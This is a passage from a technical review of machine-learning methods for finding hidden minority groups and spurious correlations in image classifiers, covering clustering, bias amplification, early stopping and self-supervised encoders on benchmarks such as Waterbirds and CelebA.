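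Weighting by size also changes the balance between the classes, regardless of gender. If both classes have the same number of clusters, they get equal total weight, even though blond faces make up only about a seventh of the training set. Some of the improvement on blond men could therefore come from giving more weight to blond people in general. A control with random clusters of the same sizes would help separate this effect from any gender-related one. Without that control, the 82.5% shows that a method built on task-trained clusters can work on CelebA, but not how much the embedding contributed to the result.

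### Clusters or predictions?

If a classifier relies heavily on the background, its predictions already indicate the background, and clustering its features might add nothing. Zhang and colleagues compared predictions and clusters as stand-ins for the spurious attribute. They first trained a classifier in the ordinary way, using strong regularisation or few epochs to keep it from memorising the training labels, and recorded the class it predicted for each image. To form the clusters, they reduced the classifier's features to two dimensions with UMAP and sorted all the images into as many clusters as there were classes. They then named each cluster after a class, choosing the names that best matched the training labels.

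Unlike GEORGE, this pools the classes before clustering. A waterbird that falls in the "landbird" cluster counts as a bird on land.

The clusters led to final worst-group accuracy comparable to or better than that from the predictions. On Waterbirds, a plot also showed the clusters matching the true backgrounds more closely. One possible reason is that training places the prediction boundary to fit the class labels, whereas a clustering algorithm can place a boundary wherever the features have a gap. Zhang and colleagues call the closer match preliminary. They also chose between the stand-ins using validation images with group labels, which someone looking for unknown groups wouldn't have.

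Zhang and colleagues used the clusters in all their main experiments. Their second network learns similar features for images of the same class from different clusters, and different features for images of different classes from the same cluster. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. With the true attribute in place of the clusters, it reached 90.1% and 89.2%, only 1.6 and 0.4 points higher. This is stronger evidence for task-trained features than GEORGE's results, although Zhang and colleagues used validation group labels to tune the method and select the first classifier.

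They report that the first classifier identified the spurious attribute with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. If the Waterbirds figure refers to the training images, it is less impressive than it looks, because copying the class label would be right for 95% of them and find no minority examples. Overall accuracy matters less than whether the errors fall on the minority groups.

Retraining can be sensitive to such errors. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a version of their digit task in which 99.5% of the images had the matching colour, and replaced some of the true colour labels at random. Replacing 1% lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 76.5%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 53.2%. When a group is this rare, mislabelled majority images can outnumber its real members even at a low error rate.

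### Does long training erase the groups?

Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020, is a theoretical reason to expect clustering these features to fail. When training continues after a network has stopped making errors on the training set, the last-layer features of each class draw together until they nearly coincide, and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible. If every waterbird image ended up at the same point, clustering could not find groups among them.

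Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, give the usual measure of the first effect:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

*C* is the number of classes, Σ_W describes the spread of the features within classes, and Σ_B describes the spread of the class centres (the dagger marks a generalised inverse). The measure is in effect the ratio of within-class spread to between-class spread, and collapse means that it approaches zero. Theorists have derived collapse from a simplified model in which the network can place each image's features anywhere. The images play no part in that model, so a bird's background couldn't affect its features.

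A ratio near zero means that classes are tight compared with the distances between them, but the small variation left within each class could still have structure. Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. When they trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it converged, both signs of collapse appeared.

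Within each merged class, however, the two original classes still formed separate clusters in a t-SNE plot, and remained separate after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues then reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, used k-means to split each merged class in two, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier scored over 93% on the original ten-class test, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on the real labels.

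Likewise, in the earlier example of waterbirds at the corners of a rectangle, the clusters stay the same if collapse shrinks both sides a hundredfold. Collapse hurts clustering within a class only if it shrinks the difference between the groups faster than it shrinks everything else.

The experiment doesn't settle whether that happens to minority groups. Airplanes and dogs look nothing alike, so a network has to learn to recognise each of them to give both the same label. The two halves of each merged class were also the same size. Waterbirds on land are only 5% of their class and differ from the rest mainly in a background that misleads the classifier. A network that has memorised those 56 images could have moved their features in among those of the other waterbirds. Yang and colleagues do show that groups can stay separate even when the model is equally accurate on them, a case that Sohoni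 and colleagues' argument doesn't cover.

Seo and colleagues' plot is more direct evidence about a spurious attribute, gender, because it still separated men from women after 100 epochs of training on hair colour. But it showed people without blond hair, among whom neither gender is rare.

It may be safer to take the features before collapse begins. Yang and colleagues found that the ten original classes formed ten clusters earlier in training, before merging into five. The strong regularisation in GEORGE and the short training that Zhang and colleagues used for their digits both stop a network from fitting its training set completely.

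Another option is to cluster images that the network hasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether this would avoid the problem. Hui and colleagues (2022) concluded that collapse occurs only on training images, but Galanti and colleagues (2021) found that it extends to test images and even to new classes. If Hui and colleagues are right, one could train a classifier on each half of the data and use it to cluster the other half. On Waterbirds, each classifier would learn from only about 28 waterbirds on land, which would probably make it rely on the background even more.

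## Making the model rely more on the spurious attribute before clustering

Ordinary training makes a classifier's features harder to cluster into the hidden groups, because a network with spare capacity learns to recognise birds as well as water and memorises the images that break the correlation. On the version of NICO++ with 95% correlation, Yenamandra and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate on the minority groups of its training set than on the majority groups. The case for clustering task-trained features is based on a larger gap than this.

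A further step is to train a second, worse classifier just for clustering, one that deliberately relies more on the spurious attribute. This is called bias amplification. FACTS, a method by Yenamandra and colleagues, amplifies the bias with heavy weight decay and then clusters the biased model's output.

### Why weight decay amplifies the bias

A linear example shows the effect. Suppose the bird moves the input by ±1 along one axis, the background moves it by ±B along another, and a share p of the birds are on the wrong background. The bird always gives the right answer, so a linear regression with no penalty ignores the background. With a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, using both is cheaper. The background's contribution to the score, relative to the bird's, becomes

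$$\frac{(1-2p)\,B^2\,\lambda}{\lambda+4p(1-p)\,B^2}$$

This is zero when λ is zero and rises towards (1 − 2p)B². With p = 0.05 and B = 1.5, the background outweighs the bird once λ passes 0.42, and the regression then misclassifies every waterbird on land. But the penalty also shrinks both weights, so the difference in score between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is largest at a λ of about 0.65 and then falls back towards zero.

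Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that in regression with many features, reliance on the spurious attribute similarly rises and then falls as the weight decay penalty grows. They measure reliance by replacing the foreground of an image, for instance by putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and checking how far the output still follows the original label. They also prove, under some conditions, that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still growing. Getting the most biased model therefore takes more weight decay than tuning for accuracy would give, but not as much as possible.

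### Choosing the penalty without group labels

FACTS tries five strengths of weight decay, from 0.001 to 2, and trains a network with each. Every batch contains the classes in equal proportions, because a heavily penalised network might otherwise predict the largest class for everything. From each run, FACTS keeps the version of the network with the highest training accuracy and computes

$$\sigma(\lambda)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\operatorname{Var}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\big[\,p_\lambda(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

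Here *C* is the number of classes, *D_c* holds the images of class *c*, and *p_λ(y | x)* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. FACTS picks the strength with the largest σ.

The probability a network gives to the correct class varies little across images if the network has fitted every image, because the probabilities are all near 1. It also varies little if the penalty is so strong that the network gives about 1/6 to each of six classes. In both cases the variance is near zero. If the network is confidently right about the majority and confidently wrong about a 5% minority, the variance is about 0.048. In Yenamandra and colleagues' sweep of penalty strengths, the strength with the highest variance also gave the model that ranked minority images best.

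However, the variance doesn't show why the network is unsure of some images. A network that got a random half of each class wrong would have a variance of 0.25, five times higher. Keeping the version with the best training accuracy gives some protection, but hard or mislabelled images could still influence the choice.

### Clustering the biased model's scores

FACTS next fits a separate Gaussian mixture to each class, using the validation images. It describes each image by two vectors. One is the biased model's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities. The other is an embedding from CLIP, the vision-language model. The mixture maximises

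$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;\mathcal N(b_i;\nu_j,\Lambda_j)^{\alpha}$$

The sum over *i* runs over the images of the class, and the sum over *j* runs over its *k* clusters, of which FACTS uses 36. The factors are:

- *p_j*, the share of images in cluster *j*.
- The density of the image's CLIP embedding *z_i* under the cluster's first Gaussian, with centre *μ_j* and spread *Σ_j*. This favours clusters of images with similar content.
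- The density of the image's logits *b_i* under the cluster's second Gaussian, with centre *ν_j* and spread *Λ_j*. This favours clusters of images that the biased model scores alike.
- The exponent *α*, which sets how much the logits count. Yenamandra and colleagues used 0.25 on NICO++ at 95% correlation, a value they chose with the silhouette score.

FACTS multiplies the densities, so an image has to fit a cluster in both respects. It then assigns each image to its most likely cluster and shows the user the clusters on which the model is least accurate.

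Six logits can separate five minority groups in NICO++ because each context is tied to a different class. A biased model gives a bird in water a high score for "water vehicle" and a bird in dim lighting a high score for "plant". The logits wouldn't separate two contexts in this way if neither were tied to another class. With only two classes, the logits amount to little more than one number, much like the score that GEORGE clustered on Waterbirds.

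### What amplification adds on NICO++

Yenamandra and colleagues first tested the biased model without clustering. They ranked the training images of each class by the probability of the correct label, lowest first, and computed the average precision, which is high when minority images come near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.05 at this correlation. The ordinary model scored 0.14 and the amplified model 0.31. The gap in training accuracy between majority and minority groups widened from 0.1 to 23 percentage points.

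Other ways of increasing reliance on the spurious attribute did less well. Freezing the ImageNet features and training only the output layer scored 0.25. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the network's ability to fit exceptions. The approach in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) scored 0.22. It gives each training image its own trainable correction, so that the network has less need to memorise that image. A loss function that emphasises images that are already easy for the network scored 0.13, no better than ordinary training.

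The next comparison changes what goes into the mixture. The figures are precision-at-10 on NICO++ at 95% correlation.

| Input to the mixture | Precision-at-10 |
| --- | --- |
| Predicted class only | 0.26 |
| CLIP only | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted class | 0.38 |
| CLIP and ordinary model's logits | 0.36 |
| Biased model's logits only | 0.58 |
| CLIP and biased model's logits | 0.62 |

The most informative comparison is between 0.36 and 0.62, which differ only in the source of the logits. Adding CLIP to the biased logits improves the result by only 0.04. The full set of logits does far better than the predicted class, probably because the biased model still classifies many minority images correctly while raising the misleading class's score.

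The lower scores in the table may be no better than chance. The test set has 50 images of every group, so a given group would make up, on average, 0.17 of ten images drawn at random from a class. But the measure uses the best cluster for each group, and the best of 36 random sets of ten would average about 0.44. If all 36 clusters count, only the two rows with biased logits score clearly above chance.

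Yenamandra and colleagues' main comparison is between FACTS and Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings together with an ordinary classifier's predictions. On NICO++ at 95% correlation, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27, and the gap was similar at 75% and 90%. The two tied at 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of amplification, because Domino also differs in fitting a single mixture to all the classes together and using only the predicted class. A later paper, *ViG-Bias* (2024), reports similar figures for NICO++ at 95% correlation, 61.0% for FACTS and 24.0% for Domino, but has FACTS ahead on Waterbirds and CelebA.

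Even the best-matching clusters miss most of each group, with an average recall of 34% for FACTS and 15% for Domino. Yenamandra and colleagues didn't retrain a classifier on these clusters, so their results don't show how much the clusters would raise worst-group accuracy.

### Clustering before the network memorises the exceptions

Memorisation takes time, so stopping training early can also produce a biased model. In the linear example, the first training step from zero weights changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature covaries with the label. The background then outweighs the bird by a factor of (1 − 2p)B², which is also the limit as the penalty grows.

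Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove a version of this for a two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first steps. The contributions of the true feature *v_c* and the spurious feature *v_s* to the output both grow steadily, at rates proportional to

$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

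Here *n* is the number of training images, *n_c* is the number in the class, and *n_{c,s}* and *n_{c',s}* are the numbers with the spurious feature in this class and the other. Of the 1,113 waterbirds in Waterbirds, 1,057 are on water, compared with 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. By this formula, the water feature outweighs the bird feature if its squared strength is more than about 1.3 times the bird feature's.

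Clustering needs less than that. In this idealised data, every waterbird has the same true feature, so apart from noise, the outputs for waterbirds on water and on land differ only because of the background. The outputs separate the two groups once the background's contribution exceeds the noise. Part of that noise comes from variation in how the birds look, so a highly varied class is harder to split.

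Yang, Gan and colleagues built SPARE on this result. It trains a network for one or two epochs, then runs k-means on the network's outputs within each class, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. It then trains a classifier on batches that draw more heavily from small clusters. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The coloured digits are from Zhang and colleagues' work, with 99.5% of images in their class's colour. In UrbanCars, the task is to classify cars as urban or country types, and the two spurious attributes are the background and an object next to the car.

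| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | SPARE | Group DRO with true groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 62.6 | 76.2 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 47.7 | 54.9 | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| Coloured digits | 0.0 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4 | 35.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 |

SPARE matches or beats group DRO with the true groups on all four, but not all of its lead over GEORGE comes from better clusters. On Waterbirds, group DRO with SPARE's clusters reached 87.6%, so 4 points of SPARE's 91.6% came from its sampling. SPARE also chose its clustering epoch by checking the clusters against true validation groups, whereas GEORGE's 76.2% used no group labels. GEORGE reached 83.8% with validation groups, which reduces the gain from the early clusters from 11 points to about 4.

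GEORGE did use validation groups for its CelebA result, and SPARE is 35 points ahead there. It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from the clusters, since the comparison that separates the effect of clusters from that of sampling covers only Waterbirds.

Yang, Gan and colleagues also tried SPARE without validation groups on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and saw that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. After retraining, accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. SPARE's clusters also captured more of the minority images than GEORGE's (92.8% against 85.4%). But Yang, Gan and colleagues labelled the backgrounds only after SPARE had revealed the problem, so the test covers an attribute that SPARE was already known to find.

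### Is there a safe window?

Stopping early helps only if the network learns the shortcut well before it memorises the minority images that don't fit it. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) argue that even deliberately biased models memorise these images within a few epochs. They therefore train the biased model only on artificial images, so that it can't memorise real ones. For each class, an image generator trained on the training set produces 1,000 new images, nearly all with the usual background.

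Ciranni and colleagues then treat the model's mistakes on the real images as the minority group and run group DRO. This gives 90.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, or 90.8% if they keep only the mistakes with an unusually high loss. One could instead cluster the same biased model's features.

Their minority labels are less accurate than this result suggests. The biased model sorts 89% of the Waterbirds training images correctly into majority and minority, but labeling every image "majority" would get 95% right. At 89%, no more than about 31% of the images it flags as minority can truly be minority images. GEORGE's clusters had similar precision but led to much lower worst-group accuracy, so final accuracies from different papers are a poor way to compare the quality of the groups.

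*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* disputes the need to act early. After full training on Waterbirds, blurring the image changed the prediction for about 70% of the images in each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Rebalancing with group labels inferred from these changes raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. In preliminary tests, the signal was weaker earlier in training. All these figures come from a single run on one dataset.

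Another alternative is to keep the ordinary classifier but look for candidate groups outside its features. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) derives candidate splits from several networks' representations of the same images, then tests each split in the classifier's own features. It argues that groups estimated from those features alone may mix the spurious attribute with noise and other variation.

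### When the true feature is the easier one

All these amplification methods work only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label. If it isn't, restricting the network or stopping training early leaves a model that relies on the true feature. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments with artificial biases and found that models exaggerated a bias mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the class.

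*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a more exact condition, proving that the network at first learns the spurious feature faster than the true one when the spurious feature's strength, discounted for the examples that break the correlation, exceeds the true feature's strength. The attribute must therefore be both conspicuous enough and correlated strongly enough with the label. Researchers can't check this condition in advance for an attribute they haven't identified.

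A network also doesn't always learn a spurious attribute first, even when the attribute is very simple. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the digit, and trained a convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the network still mostly predicted the digit shown. It began to rely on the pixel only late in training, and continued to rely on it less than on the digit itself. Clustering this network's outputs after an epoch or two would probably have missed the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, the SGD-trained network relied on it much more.

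The optimiser also affects which features a network relies on. Networks trained on the same images with Muon, a newer optimiser, learned both features from the start and ended up relying more on the pixel. Yenamandra and colleagues tested FACTS only on ResNet-50s trained with SGD, so the best way to amplify a bias may differ for networks trained with other optimisers.

### Several spurious attributes, or none

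FACTS assumes that each image has at most one spurious attribute. A photograph of a car can easily have two, such as the background and a nearby object in UrbanCars, and methods that correct for one may then make the model rely more on the other. With JTT, which retrains on the images that an early model gets wrong, accuracy fell by 8.1 points when only the background was unusual, by 13.3 when only the nearby object was, and by 40.1 when both were. With SPARE, it fell by 5.3, 3.1 and 8.9 points.

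So clustering early outputs can work with two attributes, at least when both point to the same class. Images with two usual attributes then score at one end, images with two unusual attributes at the other, and images with one of each in between. But if the two attributes are equally strong, images with an unusual background get the same score as images with an unusual object, so clustering the scores can't separate them.

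Newer work considers several spurious attributes at once. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) trains a model to expose several spurious cues and then suppresses its reliance on them. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) allows each class to have more than one spurious attribute and assumes that these attributes are unknown. Neither paper tests FACTS, and it remains unclear how the FACTS mixture would divide images in which two attributes are associated with different classes.

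Rare subclasses, such as the eights in the digit task, may have no correlation to amplify, so making the model more biased would not necessarily move them in a particular direction. Heavy weight decay may still lower the model's confidence on the eights, since the training data contains so few. But it would also lower confidence on badly written digits of every other kind, and the eights would be mixed in with those.

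## The case for self-supervised encoders

When a task-trained network memorises the class labels of the exceptions, its embedding can stop showing the groups. A self-supervised encoder never sees class labels, so it can't memorise those of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its training also doesn't push it to discard an attribute just because the attribute is irrelevant to the class label. Attributes that serve as shortcuts, such as a background that fills most of the picture, are often easy to learn, and the encoder may well learn them without labels. The hope is that its embedding will show the groups without anyone having to stop training at the right moment.

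This argument applies only to labels. An encoder can still memorise things about the images, and *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that self-supervised models learn to associate particular foreground objects with particular backgrounds. The encoders in this section learn mostly from the task's own images, unlike large general-purpose ones such as DINOv2.

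Most of the experiments use contrastive learning, in which the encoder has to pick out the other altered view of the same image from among views of other images. SimCLR and MoCo, two widely used methods, both minimise a loss of this form:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\,q\cdot k^{+}/\tau}+\sum_{i}e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\tau}}$$

Here *q* is the embedding of one view, *k⁺* is the embedding of its partner, and the *k_i* are the embeddings of other images. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the other images that look most similar. An attribute helps match the two views if it stays the same across them and differs between images, as a water background usually does.

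### A linear probe in place of clusters

The best-known method built on this idea is uLA, short for unsupervised logit adjustment, which Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues describe in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder with MoCo on the training images, without labels.
2. Freeze it and train a linear probe on its features to predict the task's class labels.
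3. Treat the class that the probe predicts as the value of the spurious attribute. If the probe calls a picture "waterbird", count it as having a water background.
4. Train the final classifier, starting from the same encoder, with a correction for what the attribute alone would suggest.

The correction in step 4 changes the classifier's scores during training:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(h(x)_y+\eta\,\log \hat p(y\mid b(x))\big)$$

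In this formula, *h(x)_y* is the classifier's score for class *y*, *b(x)* is the probe's prediction, and *p̂(y | b)* is the estimated share of class *y* among training images with that prediction. η sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the probe followed the background perfectly on Waterbirds. Only 1.6% of the training images with a land background show waterbirds, so with η = 1 the correction puts "waterbird" about 4.1 points behind "landbird" on every image with a land background. To classify a waterbird on land correctly, the network has to overcome that gap using the bird itself. The correction already accounts for what the background predicts, so the network gains little by learning it too. At test time, uLA drops the correction and uses *h(x)* alone.

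uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5% on CelebA and 86.1% on Waterbirds, without group labels in training or validation. Ordinary training scored 47.2% and 72.6%, and group DRO with the true groups scored 88.9% and 91.4%. The CelebA result varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence about self-supervision, because Tsirigotis and colleagues didn't use MoCo there. To match earlier work, they used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 from a public PyTorch repository, whose standard weights were trained on ImageNet's labels. CelebA is the better test because its encoder was trained with MoCo on the CelebA images.

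### What the probe reveals about the embedding

uLA never clusters anything. Its probe uses the class labels to find a direction in the embedding, and it makes use of the fact that a linear classifier on frozen features is too simple to memorise many exceptions.

Some of the paper's measurements are relevant to clustering. Corrupted CIFAR-10 adds noise to photographs in ten classes, and most images in a class have that class's own type of noise. In the version where 1% are minority images, which have a different type, a probe trained to predict the class was right on 98.9% of ordinary validation images. It was right on 36.5% of a test set where every type of noise was equally common in every class. If its accuracy within each group is the same in both sets, it gets about 70% of minority images wrong, and they make up about two-thirds of its validation mistakes.

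That is a strong signal for a group this rare. In *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary ResNet-18 on a corrupted CIFAR-10 training set in which 5% of the images were minority images. By comparison, that model misclassified only 0.06% of the minority images it was trained on. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is for held-out images and the other for training images, but the gap is in line with the argument about memorisation.

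Tsirigotis and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the type of noise, and it scored 82.1% on the balanced test set. In training, the noise labels and the class labels agreed on 99% of the images, so either probe could have learned either attribute. Both mostly learned the noise, probably because it accounts for more of the variation in the embedding than the object does, so a linear classifier can use it more easily.

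This is still less than k-means needs. The probe's labels filter out everything unrelated to the class, so the spurious attribute only has to outweigh the class. The evidence from uLA therefore supports the class-centre method of Li, Liu and colleagues, which has much the same requirement, better than it supports k-means.

### How much of the gain comes from the groups?

uLA uses the encoder both for the probe and for the final classifier's starting weights. Better starting weights can raise worst-group accuracy even if the inferred groups are poor.

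This happened on a task in which a network has to name the shape of an object held by a robot arm, and the training set shows each shape in only three of six colours. uLA scored 80.5% on a balanced test set, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training. But the same method with the true colours did much better still, and Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement to the pretraining. (Clustering couldn't have found the missing groups in any case, because the training set contained no examples of them.)

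On CelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10, using the inferred attribute worked almost as well as using the true one. Pretraining without the correction helped little on either dataset. This is the best evidence that the encoder had captured gender on CelebA, although the settings for this comparison were chosen using validation images with group labels.

uLA's accuracy also depended on the self-supervised method. With 1% minority images in corrupted CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged over the groups was 62.5% with MoCo, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins. BYOL matches views of an image without comparing them to other images. Barlow Twins trains each output feature to agree across views and to be uncorrelated with the others. Group DRO scored only 38.3% even with the true groups, so most of uLA's lead over it must come from the starting weights and the form of the correction rather than from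 better groups.

Tsirigotis and colleagues suggest that Barlow Twins does worse because the correlations between features differ between the biased training set and the balanced test set. If the low score reflects a weaker signal from the attribute, a simpler explanation may be that uncorrelated features spread information evenly over many directions, which makes one attribute less likely to dominate. That would make Barlow Twins a poor choice for k-means too, but the comparison evaluates only the final classifier.

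### Choosing settings with the same encoder

To choose settings without group labels, Tsirigotis and colleagues sort the validation images by true class and by the class the probe predicts, then average the final classifier's accuracy over all combinations. For tasks with few classes, they use the lowest accuracy instead.

On corrupted CIFAR-10, across many random settings for each version, this score had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on the balanced test set when it used a probe on a self-supervised encoder, and 0.69 when it used a proxy trained entirely on the class labels. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.72 to 0.89 and 0.59 to 0.77), and the comparison covers only one dataset.

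They again attribute this to memorisation. If the proxy's predictions hardly differ from the true labels, sorting the validation images by both adds nothing, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy.

### Making an encoder more biased without labels

FACTS amplifies the bias of a classifier with weight decay, and Park and colleagues found a way to do something similar without labels. They first noticed that networks trained on more strongly correlated data produce embeddings that vary in fewer directions. They measured this with the effective rank:

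$$\rho=-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i$$

The σ̄_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, scaled to sum to one, and describe how widely the data spreads in each direction. The effective rank is zero if all the spread is in one direction and largest when the spread is equal in all directions. It fell as the correlation rose, for both coloured digits and corrupted CIFAR-10, and for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

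Park and colleagues then forced the rank down on purpose, by adding this term to the training loss:

$$\ell_{\text{rank}}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}C_{ij}^{2}$$

*C_ij* is the correlation between features *i* and *j* over a batch of images. The term is lowest when every feature is perfectly correlated with every other, so the embedding effectively varies along only one direction. An embedding this limited tends to keep the easy attribute and lose the harder one. When Park and colleagues trained a second network to redraw coloured digits from such an embedding, the redrawn images kept the colour, but the digit was blurred and sometimes changed into the one that usually had that colour.

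The term uses no labels, so it works with either kind of training, and the paper reports results for both. The main Waterbirds figures come from a classifier trained on the class labels. Treating its training-set mistakes as the minority group gave 55% precision and 55% recall, compared with 38% precision and 12% recall for an ordinary classifier and 49% for both measures with JTT.

A test with two spurious attributes was also supervised. Each digit had a coloured background on the left that matched its class in 99% of images, and one on the right that matched in 95%. When only the right-hand colour was mismatched, an ordinary network was still 96.6% accurate, so it made little use of that colour. With the rank term, accuracy fell to 41.6% because the network had come to rely on both colours. A method that emphasises easy images left the weaker colour almost unused.

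Park and colleagues call their self-supervised version DeFund. They trained one encoder with SimCLR alone and a second with SimCLR plus the rank term. They then trained a linear probe on the second encoder, treated the images the probe misclassified as the minority group, and gave those images extra weight when training a linear classifier on the first encoder. The table shows percentage accuracy on minority images. UTKFace is a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race.

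| Task (spurious attribute) | SimCLR | SimCLR with rank term | Extra weight on SimCLR's own mistakes | DeFund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UTKFace gender (age) | 36.4 | 26.6 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| UTKFace race (gender) | 56.3 | 50.9 | 58.3 | 63.7 |
| CelebA make-up (gender) | 46.9 | 43.9 | 50.1 | 58.4 |

The rank term makes a self-supervised encoder more biased (second column), and using the more biased encoder improves detection of the minority images by 5 to 8 points (last two columns). The improvement comes from recall. On the first task, recall rose from 45% to 76%, while precision stayed at 68% to 69%. Of the other two tasks, one had precision of about 30% and recall of 51%, and the other had precision of about 55% and recall of 32%.

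These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Park and colleagues chose the reported settings by their accuracy on the test set's minority images. Their encoders also started from pretrained weights in the PyTorch library, so they had learned from more than the task's own images.

A self-supervised encoder can learn from unlabelled images, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the rank term. Park and colleagues kept the hair-colour labels for only 10% of CelebA and used the rest unlabelled. DeFund then had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 30.8% for ordinary training on the labelled tenth. But JTT scored 79.2% from the same labelled tenth, so the unlabelled images may have added little.

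### When one attribute crowds out another

An encoder that only has to match views can stop learning once a few attributes are enough to match them, a problem called feature suppression. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) demonstrated it in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* by placing two handwritten digits on a canvas, keeping the first 20 pixels wide and varying the size of the second. When both were 20 pixels wide, a probe on SimCLR's features recognised the first digit with 98.7% accuracy. When the second was 60 pixels wide, accuracy on the first fell to 24.9%, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network. A network trained on labels for the digits stayed above 99%.

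In another experiment, they gave each image extra channels holding a random number, which was the same in both views. A few bits were enough to stop the encoder from learning any useful image features, because the number alone identified the partner view. Larger batches and other contrastive losses didn't solve the problem, and preliminary tests with BYOL showed the same problem.

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) say an encoder suppresses an attribute if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the attribute's value, so that no probe or clustering method could recover it. They prove that, when attributes are independent and evenly distributed, for any attribute some encoders that minimise the contrastive loss suppress it and others separate its values completely. Training to a lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee that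 the embeddings keep the hidden attribute. Across 33 encoders trained on images of coloured, textured shapes, a lower loss was associated with better recognition of colour and worse recognition of shape and texture.

When the goal is to find hidden groups, a contrastive encoder can suppress the class without harm, but it may also suppress a spurious attribute that is small or subtle. The chest drain in the X-ray example takes up little of the image, so the encoder could match two views by the shape of the ribcage without encoding the drain. Training a classifier on the task encourages it to represent the drain, because the drain predicts the label.

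The temperature shifts this balance. Robinson and colleagues found that a high temperature favoured colour, the easy feature, and a low one favoured shape and texture at colour's expense. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised recognition of the small digit beside a 60-pixel-wide one from the 24.9% reported above to 88.5%. Park and colleagues saw the same tendency on faces, where higher temperatures went with a lower effective rank and lower accuracy on minority images. One could therefore raise the temperature to look for a large, obvious shortcut and lower it to look for a subtle one, but would have to try both if the attribute were unknown.

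### The alterations decide what survives

The image alterations used in training, called augmentations, also determine which attributes an encoder keeps. Researchers choose them to help with recognising objects. As Chen and colleagues explain, SimCLR changes colours at random because an encoder could otherwise match views by their overall colour and learn much less about the objects. The same change could erase a spurious attribute that consists of colour. One of the contexts in NICO++ is dim lighting, and an encoder that sees each picture at several brightness levels learns to ignore part of what defines that context. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) lists such destructive augmentations among the known causes of feature suppression.

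Hamidieh and colleagues give a simple model of this effect, with two classes, two backgrounds and four groups of equal size. Let α be the chance that two views of an image appear to differ in class only, β the chance that they differ in background only, γ the chance that they differ in both, and ρ the chance that they differ in neither. For a common variant of the contrastive loss, the background and the class then move the embedding by distances proportional to

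$$\sqrt{\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma}$$

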